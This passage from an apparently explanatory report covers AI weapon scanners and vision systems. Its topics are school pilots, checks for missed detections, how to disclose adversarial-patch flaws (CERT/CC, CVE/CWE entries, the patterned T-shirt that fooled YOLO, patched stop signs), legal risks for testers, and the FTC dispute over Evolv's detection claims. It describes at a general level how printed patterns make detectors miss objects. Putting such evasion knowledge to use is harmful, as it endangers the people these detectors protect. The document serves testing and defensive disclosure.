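A pilot programme isn't a substitute for these trials. Anne Arundel County, also in Maryland, is trying four scanners at different sites and in different lighting, according to WMAR-2 News' *Anne Arundel County schools launch a new AI weapons detection pilot program*. The district should learn a good deal about queues and false alarms, but it can measure misses only if somebody brings test items. A shorter pilot is even less likely to reveal a miss. The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* describes plans for a free 30-day pilot of the camera software VOLT AI in three high-school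 communities in Montgomery County, Maryland. If we suppose, purely for illustration, that a gun appears on camera at each school once in ten years, the chance of one appearing during the pilot is about one in 40.

### Checking people and footage without alerts

A second detection method can find objects that the first one missed. At an entrance, staff could search a random sample of the people who didn't trigger an alert, or send them through a conventional metal detector. Checking only people who triggered alerts would measure false alarms, not missed objects.

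Suppose Baltimore City checked 5 per cent of its 9,800 entries without alerts every morning for 180 school days, or 88,200 checks a year. If the checks found nothing, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of such entries with a weapon would be about 3 in 88,200. Across all 1.76 million entries without alerts, that limit still allows for up to about 60 missed weapons a year, even if the checks never miss anything. A result of zero would be much better evidence than the district has now, but it would require 490 intrusive checks a day, and the district would need legal advice before starting.

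For cameras, the second method could be another detector or a person watching a sample of the video. Another detector is cheaper, but it may have been trained on similar images and so miss the same objects. A person may be more likely to notice an unusual object, but will get tired and can watch only a tiny share of the footage.

Stored video lets an operator investigate a miss discovered later. The operator should also keep footage from cameras that don't run detection, since it may show what the other cameras didn't capture. Storage can be expensive: at 2 megabits per second, 9,500 cameras produce about 6.2 million gigabytes in 30 days. Keeping video longer also creates a larger record of children's movements. Stored video can't recover details that the cameras never captured clearly. In one Maryland school incident, the Maryland Center for School Safety found that poor lighting and camera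 positions had made the initial footage inadequate for identifying the perpetrator.

Detection software discards any detection that scores below its confidence threshold. If the vendor saves those that fall just short, staff can also review a random sample of them for real weapons. This takes less time than watching hours of video, though most of the pictures will show phones, tools and other harmless objects. The review can't find a weapon that was never in view or that scored close to zero, as one might in a deliberate attack.

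### Comparing software versions

A software update can cause a detector to miss objects it used to detect, without any visible fault. Before installing one, the operator or vendor can run the old and new versions on the same stored footage, including footage from earlier trials with known items. Staff then look at every object that only one version reports.

Comparing totals isn't enough to show whether an update has made a detector worse. Suppose the old and new versions each find 50 of 60 test items, but the new one finds six that the old one missed and misses six that the old one found. The overall score hasn't changed, but the new version may have become worse in one corridor or at night. A fall in daily alerts after an update is ambiguous for the same reason, since the software may be raising fewer false alarms over laptops or missing more guns.

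Comparing a detector's old and new versions requires the vendor's cooperation, because the operator may not have access to the old version or even know when the software changed. The comparison also can't reveal an object that both versions miss, unless the operator already knows the object is there.

### Deliberate evasion or ordinary error

When an operator does discover a miss, the likeliest explanations are ordinary ones, and most are quicker to check than an attack. The investigation can start with the camera's position and settings, then move on to the image, the model and the object:

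| What the investigation finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No camera running detection had the object in view | Poor coverage |
| The object was in view, but a person can't make it out in the stored image | Poor lighting, too much distance or too little detail |
| The software detected the object, but nobody received or acted on the alert | A fault in alerting or review |
| The detector also misses an ordinary object of the same type in the same place | Ordinary model error |
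| The detector finds the ordinary object but repeatedly misses the one with an unusual pattern | The pattern is probably causing the miss |

According to Omnilert, the model never received an image of the gun at Antioch. If so, the case belongs in the first row, and testing different patterns there would reveal nothing.

Even the last row doesn't establish intent. Stronger evidence would be that the pattern closely matches a published attack, or that its owner had tested it against a detector or written about wanting to avoid one. Investigators also need the patterned object itself, since a video frame may not preserve enough detail to reproduce the pattern. Police will normally secure the weapon after a violent incident, but the operator may have to ask them to keep the clothing and anything else that appeared near the weapon in the video.

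## Reporting a failure and deciding what to publish

When an operator traces a missed detection to a patterned coat, or a researcher causes one on a test track, the vendor needs the details to repair the product, and other operators need them to protect themselves in the meantime. An attacker could use the same details. The software industry usually handles this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which the person reporting the flaw and the vendor agree on a publication date, but a detector's vendor may still have no repair by then.

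### Steps for a finder

1. Find out which company can act. A supplier can retrain the model, but only the product's vendor can change its tracking, its memory for signs or its alerts. A finder who can't tell where the fault lies should write to both.
2. Assemble the evidence. Besides the test record and raw video, the vendor needs the product's exact hardware and software versions and the number of failures with and without the object.
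3. Report privately. The first message should explain what happened and what harm could follow. The finder can send the pattern itself once the vendor has provided a secure way to receive it.
4. Agree on a publication date, and on what would justify moving it.
5. If the vendor doesn't answer, bring in a coordinator, an organization that passes reports between finders and vendors. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
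6. Publish, with advice for people who are still using the unrepaired product.

It can be hard to find out where to report a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports (CERT/CC's is one), and the forms range from 7 fields to 53. Recipients don't normally pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw that affects five companies has to file five reports. Longpre and others had already complained in 2025 that the forms were neither streamlined nor compatible with one another.

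Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. This would help someone reporting a patch that fools many products built on the same model. But the project grew out of work on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, and the 32 organizations it consulted include no maker of cars, drones or weapon scanners. Someone who finds that a patch on a stop sign fools a car will probably still have to look up the car maker's own address for reports.

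A page of trial counts with a link to uncut video is more likely to get a quick answer than a long paper. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, people who handle reports of software flaws described a flood of duplicates, false positives and long AI-written submissions. They asked for short reports with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The number of reports may also slow a coordinator's response. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026), the response team at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 360 to 400 cases open at a time.

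### How long to wait

CERT/CC's policy is to publish 45 days after it first contacts the vendor, whether or not a fix exists, except in unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details, to give users time to install the fix. These policies change, so a finder should check the current version before proposing a date.

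Deadlines like these put pressure on a reluctant vendor to repair a flaw, but they don't help much if the vendor can't repair it. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) point out that official guidance on disclosure assumes a patch will usually follow. They describe a competition to make image classifiers harder to fool. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, yet attacks still worked on it more than half the time.

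Cost can also rule out a repair. When OpenAI found a bug in the training data for its language model GPT-3, it decided the problem didn't justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A detector is much cheaper to retrain, though validating and installing the new model still takes time.

A disclosure agreement for a detector should set a date by which the vendor warns operators and a later date when the finder publishes. The warning should tell operators what they can do, such as switching off automatic braking for signs or adding a guard at an entrance. The vendor doesn't need a new model to meet the first date, and if it misses that date, the finder has good reason not to extend the second.

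In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial that goes further. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date, but no technical details. For ordinary software, this gives an attacker little help. Announcing that a certain car has a flaw in its stop-sign recognition would help an attacker more, because methods for attacking stop-sign detectors are already public.

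### A warning with no vendor to notify

CERT/CC published a note on the general weakness, numbered VU#425163, on 19 March 2020. It covers every neural network trained by gradient descent, the usual training method. If $f$ is the trained network and $x$ is an input that it labels $y$, an attacker can find another input $x'$ such that

$$|x-x'|<\epsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad f(x')=y'\neq y$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small limit on the size of the change, and $y'$ is a wrong label. This definition fits slight changes to a whole image better than it fits a patch, which changes one area a lot. But the note's examples include patterned glasses that fool face recognition and road stickers that made a Tesla change lanes.

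CERT/CC notified no vendors because its note describes no particular product. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. Its general advice was to use adversarial training, test against known attacks and protect the model with other safeguards. That advice still holds, but an operator can't tell from the note whether a particular camera has the problem or how severe it is.

The severity score is also misleading. The note has a base score of 0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, but every field used to calculate that score is blank. A security team that sorts its warnings by score would put this one last, even though nobody has rated the flaw.

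Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, tried filling in the CVSS fields. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, for which they assumed an attack over a network that needs no special access and could crash a car. The score was 10.0, the maximum. They doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was the wrong tool.

The score depends almost entirely on the assumed use. If an analyst instead assumes that the attacker has to be physically present, that the attack is difficult, and that it corrupts the detector's output but affects nothing else, the same formula gives 4.2. A buyer can't make much use of either number without knowing the assumptions behind it.

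### Should a model's flaw have its own number?

Security teams track flaws with two kinds of label. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one flaw in one product, usually in stated versions, while a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number refers to a type of mistake that can occur in many products. CWE-1039 covers adversarial objects. As quoted in GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, it applies when a product recognises images or sounds automatically but "does not properly detect or handle" inputs altered to make it recognise the wrong thing.

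The label can affect whether a flaw gets fixed. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means having a CVE identifier. Many companies work the same way, using software that scans for products with listed flaws. A flaw with only a CWE number is unlikely to be on anyone's list of fixes.

Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the CERT/CC note, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE identifiers. They first considered giving one to gradient descent itself. The rules at the time seemed to support this, because a method with no secure way to use it was supposed to get a single identifier. But nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it. Several CERT/CC analysts thought a CWE entry was more suitable, partly because many organizations have to promptly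 fix anything with a CVE identifier, and they would have no fix to apply for gradient descent. The team did not settle the question.

They then considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. They called their hypothetical entry "CVE-tee", after a T-shirt whose printed pattern had hidden its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2. Such an entry could include more practical advice than a warning about gradient descent. For example, it could advise an operator to require uniforms on a site or to add infrared cameras, since a pattern that changes a person's heat image is harder to make than a printed shirt.

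CVE-tee would have its own problems. Developers have copied and adapted both models many times, and there is no list of the products that contain them. An attacker could fool any trained model whose defences they knew, so every model could have an open entry. Some researchers might stop sharing their models to avoid the stigma. Spring and colleagues didn't expect the number of entries to be unmanageable, though. They estimated at most several hundred new ones a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers of all kinds issued in 2019.

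They also foresaw a conflict between two disclosure customs. Academics who study attacks on machine learning usually publish without warning anyone, while security researchers usually tell the vendor first. Academics who test finished products have mostly followed the second custom, as the drone and four-car studies show. The conflict is greater when someone publishes an attack on a public model, because there may be no obvious vendor to warn.

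### The question in 2025 and 2026

The organizations that run the CVE system have moved towards assigning identifiers to flaws in products, not models. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. The working group that wrote it said most problems arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Its main examples were prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and a bug in the way software loads model files. NVIDIA takes a similar position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

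That position doesn't exclude physical attacks on finished products. A car's sign-recognition system is an application, so a patch that hides stop signs from it could qualify even if the same patch's effect on a public YOLO model did not. Recognition errors have also received identifiers before. In April 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-26644 for a way to deceive Windows Hello, its system for signing in by face or fingerprint. The entry is labeled CWE-1039 and lists the affected versions of Windows, so users can check whether a computer needs an update. Spring and colleagues mention an older case, in which Apple fixed a listed flaw in Face ID by improving its machine-learning models.

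Counting the entries labelled CWE-1039 is a poor way to estimate how common such flaws are, because the count would include other kinds of problems and miss every flaw that never got an identifier. For example, the label appears on a 2023 entry for several Cisco products whose inspection tool could be bypassed with specially made network traffic. In its description, Cisco attributes the problem to a flaw in the part that handles file transfers and doesn't mention a learned model.

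In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a separate process for machine learning because they think its problems differ too much from ordinary security flaws. Longpre and colleagues likewise define flaws broadly enough to include those that involve no attacker and have not yet hurt anyone. This broader definition would help with failures like the one caused by emergency lights, which Tesla placed outside its security programme, but only if the vendor has people who will act on the report.

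### Who learned what from the four-car study

Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars about their results, including the maker of the one car that failed to show patched stop signs. Under their anonymity agreement with the companies, they listed the 2023 Tesla Model 3, 2023 Toyota Camry, 2023 Nissan Sentra, 2023 Mazda CX-30 and 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of these five models is a decoy. They describe this as the least anonymity they could give the companies.

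| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the car that failed | Its own car's results | Before publication; exact date not given |
| Makers of the other three cars | Their own cars' results | Before publication; exact date not given |
| Suppliers of the cameras | Not known | Not known |
| Owners and buyers | One of five models failed | By February 2025 |
| Attackers | The same, plus which published attacks worked | By February 2025 |

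An owner of one of these cars who has only the list knows there is a one in five chance that their car is the one that failed, and a one in five chance that nobody tested it. That isn't enough to choose a different car or to stop relying on the display. An owner who knew their car had failed could simply watch for stop signs without expecting help from the car.

The agreement probably does less to stop a determined attacker. The paper shows which kinds of sign each anonymous car could display, and the car that failed was the only one of the four that displayed both. Someone could use this to narrow the list by comparing the five models. An attacker could also try the published methods on a rented car, as the researchers did.

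The arrangement still had benefits. The makers heard the results before the public did, and without a promise of anonymity some of them might have responded with legal threats. Publicly identifying a car on the basis of three slow drives per patch could also have been unfair to its maker, especially if untested rivals were worse. But these reasons only support keeping the car's name secret temporarily. The agreement would have served owners better if it had set a date for naming the car or required its maker to warn them. The researchers mention neither provision in their account.

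The camera suppliers also matter because other brands may use the same detector. The researchers say they informed the vehicle manufacturers, so those other brands would have been warned only if a manufacturer or its supplier passed the report on.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can repair soon

Publishing a flaw helps attackers immediately, while a repair may take months or never come, which is a reason to delay. But publishing also lets operators add safeguards without waiting for a repair, and attackers may find the flaw anyway. The decision depends on how large each effect is.

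Suppose a flaw causes a certain amount of harm each month, through attacks and accidents together. Publication increases that harm by a fraction $g$, because more people know how to attack. It also leads operators to adopt safeguards that prevent a fraction $m$ of the harm. Publication reduces the total if

$$(1+g)(1-m)<1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad g<\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If safeguards prevent half the harm, publication is worthwhile unless it more than doubles the harm. If they prevent only a fifth, a 25 per cent increase cancels the benefit. If operators can do nothing, publication only adds to the harm until the vendor fixes the flaw, although it may speed up the fix.

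This calculation depends heavily on whether the flaw can cause accidents without an attacker. When ordinary conditions trigger a flaw, as flashing emergency lights may do, much of the harm will happen whether or not attackers know about it, so $g$ is likely to be small. A flaw that only a computed pattern can trigger may have caused no harm so far, in which case a single copied attack would be a large increase in harm.

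In his 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Secrecy works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and don't share what they learn, and when defenders can change their defence before the next attempt. Swire argued that computer security often lacks these conditions, because an attacker can try the same program thousands of times.

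Secrecy offers little protection against attacks on car cameras because, as with software, attackers can practise in private. They can buy or rent the car, test patches on private land and throw away every one that fails. Secrecy is more useful for a school's weapon scanner, because practising on it means walking up to a guard. But the school also has much to gain from knowing about a flaw, since it can search more bags. When disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, Swire recommends sharing the information with defenders without publishing it. For a scanner, that would mean telling every school that uses it, which only the vendor may be able to do because no one else has the customer list.

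Wang and colleagues tested attacks from three teams, none of which had released its code. They rebuilt all three attacks with some help from the original teams, and their versions did about as well as the originals or better. Withholding code therefore didn't stop experts from copying the attacks, though an attacker couldn't count on the same help. Hamon and Junklewitz had another team's code and still couldn't produce reliable printed patches. Skill seems to matter more than access to the code, and an unskilled attacker would gain most from a finished pattern that only needs printing.

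Lohn and Hoffman nevertheless recommend that disclosures of machine-learning flaws include working attacks more often. Operators can't scan a model for these flaws the way they scan for outdated programs, so they need an attack to test with. Lohn and Hoffman think publishing a working attack is less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software, because attacks on machine learning are unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher could fail if a single frame from one angle revealed the launcher.

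Their two reasons partly undercut each other. An attack too unreliable to worry about is also a poor test, because an operator who tries it and sees no failure learns very little. The drone umbrella also shows that one printed pattern can work repeatedly on several products. A finder can get most of the benefit with less risk by publishing everything except the pattern and giving the pattern to operators and test laboratories that ask for it.

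The recommendation to inform users as well as vendors has firmer support. Lohn and Hoffman note that the British government doesn't disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. If governments applied that reasoning to detectors, they might never disclose any flaws in them. The reasoning is sound for repairs, but it leaves out the operator, who can add a safeguard that helps against many adversarial patches at once.

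These facts would decide most cases:

| Fact | Favours delay | Favours publication |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The vendor has one due within weeks | The vendor has no date, or has stopped supporting the product |
| Safeguards | Operators can do nothing useful | Operators can add a check or switch off a feature |
| Practice | Attackers risk being caught each time they try | Attackers can practise in private |
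| Accidents | Only a specially made object causes the failure | Ordinary conditions also cause it |
| Existing knowledge | The method is new | Others have published it, or have used it |

The finder and the vendor each know only some of these facts, so a vendor that wants more time should give a repair date and describe what it has told operators. If it does neither, the finder has little reason to wait past the agreed date.

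The finder also has to decide what to publish. Buyers and operators mainly need the product's name, the conditions in which it failed, the number of trials and advice on safeguards, while attackers mainly need the pattern. The four-car study omitted the product's name but reported which published attacks worked, nearly the opposite of what would help defenders most.

### Legal risks for finders

A finder's legal position depends on the country and on how they carried out the test. Showing a printed pattern to a camera in one's own car is very different from copying the model out of the car's computer or testing a school's camera.

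Computer-misuse laws mostly concern access to a computer without permission. The main one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ryan Calo and colleagues argued in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) that it is unclear whether the act covers fooling a model from outside. Some of them had worked on the stop-sign stickers. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, as passed, had no specific defence for security research.

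Copyright law matters mainly to a finder who extracts a model to run a white-box attack. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking a digital lock that protects software. An exemption renewed by the Librarian of Congress in 2024 allows this for good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, if the researcher takes care to avoid harm. Filming a dashboard from the passenger seat doesn't require the exemption because it doesn't involve breaking a lock.

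Contracts can forbid what the law allows. A rental agreement may prohibit using the car for tests, and software terms may prohibit taking the product apart to see how it works. A school that finds a flaw in its scanner may have agreed to keep the scanner's performance confidential. The finder should read these terms before the test, since a breach could give the vendor grounds to sue even if the finding is correct.

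Altering a real road sign carries the clearest legal risk and is the most dangerous thing a tester could do. Many US states make it an offence to alter an official sign without authority. In Britain, interfering with traffic equipment is a crime if a reasonable person would see that it could endanger someone. Putting up a false sign beside a public road can also be illegal. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by putting their own signs on the otherwise empty roof of a car park, out of sight of any public road.

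Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues found large differences in what reporting programmes accept, and a programme that excludes adversarial objects may not protect a researcher who reports one. Researchers should ask the vendor in writing whether the planned test is covered. If the vendor clearly says it is, that agreement binds only the vendor, so they still need permission from whoever owns the car, the sign and the land.

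## What vendors tell buyers, and what buyers can require

A school district can rarely test a weapon scanner thoroughly before buying it, so it depends on the vendor's account of what the scanner finds. One well-documented dispute over such an account concerns Evolv, whose scanners are at the entrances of Baltimore City's high schools. Its main product, Evolv Express, uses electromagnetic fields instead of a camera to assess the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. The dispute is also relevant to buyers of camera detectors, who have to judge the same kinds of claims about misses, false alarms and independent tests.

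### What Evolv claimed and what the FTC alleged

On 26 November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv in federal court of deceptive marketing and proposed a settlement. The table compares Evolv's claims with the allegations. It draws on the FTC's announcement, the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), and a legal summary by Inside Global Tech.

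| Evolv's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects all weapons | It missed weapons in several schools and didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings |
| It ignores harmless personal items | It raised alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles |
| It cuts labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors | Evolv told customers that a more sensitive setting might need extra staff |
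| It is a high-tech "weapons detection" system, unlike a metal detector | This is "solely a marketing distinction" |
| A "fully independent third party" tested it | Evolv helped design the test and worked with the tester to remove negative findings |

One of the FTC's examples is the 2022 stabbing in Utica, New York. School officials responded by raising the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to find more knives, but said it would still miss some and cause more false alarms.

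### How the case ended

No court has decided whether these allegations are true, because the case ended without a trial. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. A judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024. In the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv "neither admits nor denies" the allegations.

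Evolv (2024) said in its announcement that it disagreed with the allegations, that the inquiry was about "past marketing language", and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The order lets Evolv keep selling the same scanner, but the FTC alleged in its complaint that the scanner didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, which is a direct criticism of how well it works.

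Evolv also emphasized that it had paid no money, but Ferguson's statement suggests why this is weak evidence in the company's favour. The FTC sued under a section of its governing law that, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, allows only orders about present and future conduct. It could not have won refunds under that section, however strong its evidence.

Under the order, Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or AI only if they are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable" evidence for them. Evolv doesn't have to publish that evidence, but a buyer can ask to see it.

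The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Those that cancelled would owe nothing for the remaining term, but Evolv didn't have to refund what they had already paid. Only schools and districts that had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 qualified. The order excluded any that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them in a school. Evolv estimated that the offer covered about 8 per cent of its customers and 237 of its 5,323 scanners.

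These limits excluded some prominent customers. Utica's school board bought its scanners in March 2022, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. Unless it signed the contract later, it missed the start of the eligible period by less than a month. Baltimore's school system signed too late to qualify. Government Technology reports that it signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating.

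A pilot without test items seldom reveals what a scanner misses. Even so, the exclusion for pilots is presumably based on the assumption that a buyer who had tried the scanner knew what it was getting.

Schools that did qualify kept their contracts if they did nothing, and they learned little from the notice. The order fixed the notice's wording, which said that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing claims misleading but didn't identify those claims or mention missed weapons.

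The commissioners disagreed over whether the FTC could require even this much. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but not the right to cancel. Ferguson considered that right lawful but at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. A buyer who wants the option to cancel should therefore get it in the contract.

### The edited test report

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv Express in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Its public report, released in March 2022, gave the system 2.84 points out of 3, and Evolv promoted this as "third party validation".

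IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, a draft agreement names Evolv as the test's sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs estimated them at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, listed at $10,000 each. The company also drafted the scoring criteria, which included working lights and a connection icon. When NCS4 sent the first draft of the report, an Evolv executive replied that the results "appear lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts and lost more than half its pages.

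NCS4 produced a public and a private version of its report on the scanner. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the private version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it had missed in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs. That is ten misses, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent for the miss rate. The true rate is uncertain, but ten misses disprove a claim to detect all weapons. The public version left out the private version's recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers".

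An average can easily hide a result like the one for knives. Ten perfect scores of 3 and one score of 1.3 have a mean of 2.85, almost exactly what Evolv received overall. (This is only an illustration, since the real report used different criteria.)

NCS4 said that Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, and that the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores. But IPVM reports that the day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the scanner's audible alert, and that NCS4 kept the score.

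The documents are good evidence that Evolv proposed deleting unfavourable findings, but they don't establish how freely NCS4 agreed. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when BBC News asked about them. NCS4 told IPVM that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as a validation.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Many schools kept their Evolv scanners after the settlement, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund owned Evolv shares at the time, so the publisher stood to gain from good news about the company.

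Investors had also sued Evolv, alleging that it misled them about its main product, testing, contracts and accounting. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that Evolv agreed in April 2026 to pay them $15 million if the court approves. The FTC's order, by contrast, gave schools no refund.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, opened its own inquiry into Evolv in February 2024. In its first-quarter 2026 results, Evolv listed fees for "the resolution of" a matter with the agency, which suggests the inquiry had ended or was about to.

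Evolv has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). This is evidence of demand, but the new customers may know no more about missed weapons than earlier ones did.

### How to read a vendor's claims

Evolv's advertising became more cautious even before the settlement. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, found that the company promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" that November and "safer zones" a year later. Evolv also changed "10X faster than metal detectors" to "up to 10X faster". The newer claims are easier to defend but harder to check. "Up to 10X" could be true if a single venue once reached that speed, so a buyer should ask for the typical speed at a site like its own.

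An accuracy figure can be correct and still useless. Suppose 10,000 people enter a building and ten of them have weapons. A scanner that never raises an alarm correctly clears the 9,990 people without weapons, so it is 99.9 per cent accurate. A scanner that finds nine of the ten weapons but wrongly stops 500 people is only 95 per cent accurate, yet it is the better scanner. Buyers should ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, along with the items and setting used in the test.

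The miss rate and the false alarm rate should come from the same setting. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the miss rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from an ordinary one. Both figures would be true, but no customer could get both at once. A vendor could do the same with a camera detector by quoting the two rates at different confidence thresholds.

The term "false alarm rate" needs a definition. The FTC's 50 per cent could mean that half of all unarmed pupils set off the scanner, or that half of its alarms were false. In a school of 1,000 pupils where the scanner finds one weapon, the first would mean about 500 needless searches and the second only one. The FTC probably meant the first, since Ferguson says the rate undermined the scanner's advantages over metal detectors. A buyer can avoid this ambiguity by asking how many people staff would have to stop per 1,000 entries.

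Buyers can't tell from a large number of detections how many weapons a scanner missed. Evolv announced that its customers had "tagged" more than 176,000 weapons in 2022, including 93,000 guns and 83,000 knives. But its customer base more than doubled that year, so the total could have risen even if the scanner had become worse at finding weapons. A buyer learns more by asking how many test weapons the scanner missed, and out of how many attempts. The buyer can also ask how many missed weapons other customers have reported.

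When a vendor calls a test independent, who paid for it matters less than who chose the criteria, who could change the report, and whether the buyer can read the tester's first version. A laboratory can do honest work for a vendor that pays it. The buyer should also contact the tester directly. Evolv told BBC News in 2022 that a UK government body had tested its system, but the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny it. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv later changed its wording to "better reflect the process taken".

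In June 2026, Evolv's bag scanner received a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits sellers' liability for approved anti-terrorism products (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*, 2026). A school worried about knives should ask which tests the government reviewed and whether any involved knives.

A failure may also be explained as something the product never covered. After the Utica stabbing, the district's superintendent said an investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Evolv's own total for the same year included 83,000 knives, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Omnilert said that no camera running its software had the gun in view at Antioch. That may well be correct, but a school needs to know about such gaps before a shooting. In either case, the buyer should ask where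 the vendor had disclosed the limit in writing before the failure.

### Reasons for silence, and partial disclosure

Vendors have some good reasons not to publish everything. Evolv told BBC News that the full findings would give the public "a blueprint of how to get around the security-screening process", and a list of the weapons that a scanner misses would help an attacker. Results also vary with a site's settings, its layout and what people usually carry there, so a miss rate from a stadium could mislead a school. A vendor that has spent years developing its model also has a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying it.

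These reasons justify withholding some details, but they don't justify telling buyers that a scanner finds every weapon. If results vary between sites, vendors have a reason to publish the test conditions and let buyers run their own trials. How a model works may be a trade secret, but its miss rate reveals very little about that.

Vendors can warn buyers without publishing the most dangerous details. BBC News did something similar when it reported the 42 per cent miss rate for large knives but withheld the types of knife. Results for broad categories, such as handguns and large knives, would let a school see where it needs other checks. They would also give attackers a hint, so the categories shouldn't be narrower than the buyer needs to make a decision.

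A vendor can disclose more in a confidential briefing than it does publicly. Evolv offered its private test report to customers and prospective customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. But a school had to know the report existed and ask for it, and a public score of 2.84 out of 3 gave it little reason to ask. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check which buyers were warned. When BBC News asked the owner of Manchester Arena whether it had been told about the private findings, the owner declined to comment on security matters. It would be better for vendors to brief every buyer before the sale and let schools tell parents in general terms what the scanner can't do.

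If naming even a category would reveal too much, the vendor can say that a weakness exists and recommend a safeguard. For example, it could tell schools that the scanner misses some weapons at the schools' current setting and advise random bag searches. The schools could act on this without knowing which weapons it misses.

### Terms to put in a contract

The draft terms below turn these points into obligations. The time limits are examples, and a lawyer should adapt the wording to local law.

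| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Testing | The buyer, or a tester it chooses, may test the product at any time with items from an agreed list, and may publish miss and false alarm rates by broad category. |
| Known evasions | Before signing, the vendor will disclose every repeatable way it knows to avoid detection. It will report new ones within 10 days of learning of them, with a recommended safeguard. |
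| Model changes | The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its settings, with results on the same test items before and after. |
| Logs | The vendor will keep alerts, staff decisions, settings and software versions for 12 months, and supply them within 5 days of a request. |
| Leaving | If the product fails an agreed test or the vendor breaks a term above, the buyer may cancel, owe nothing further and recover fees paid in advance. |

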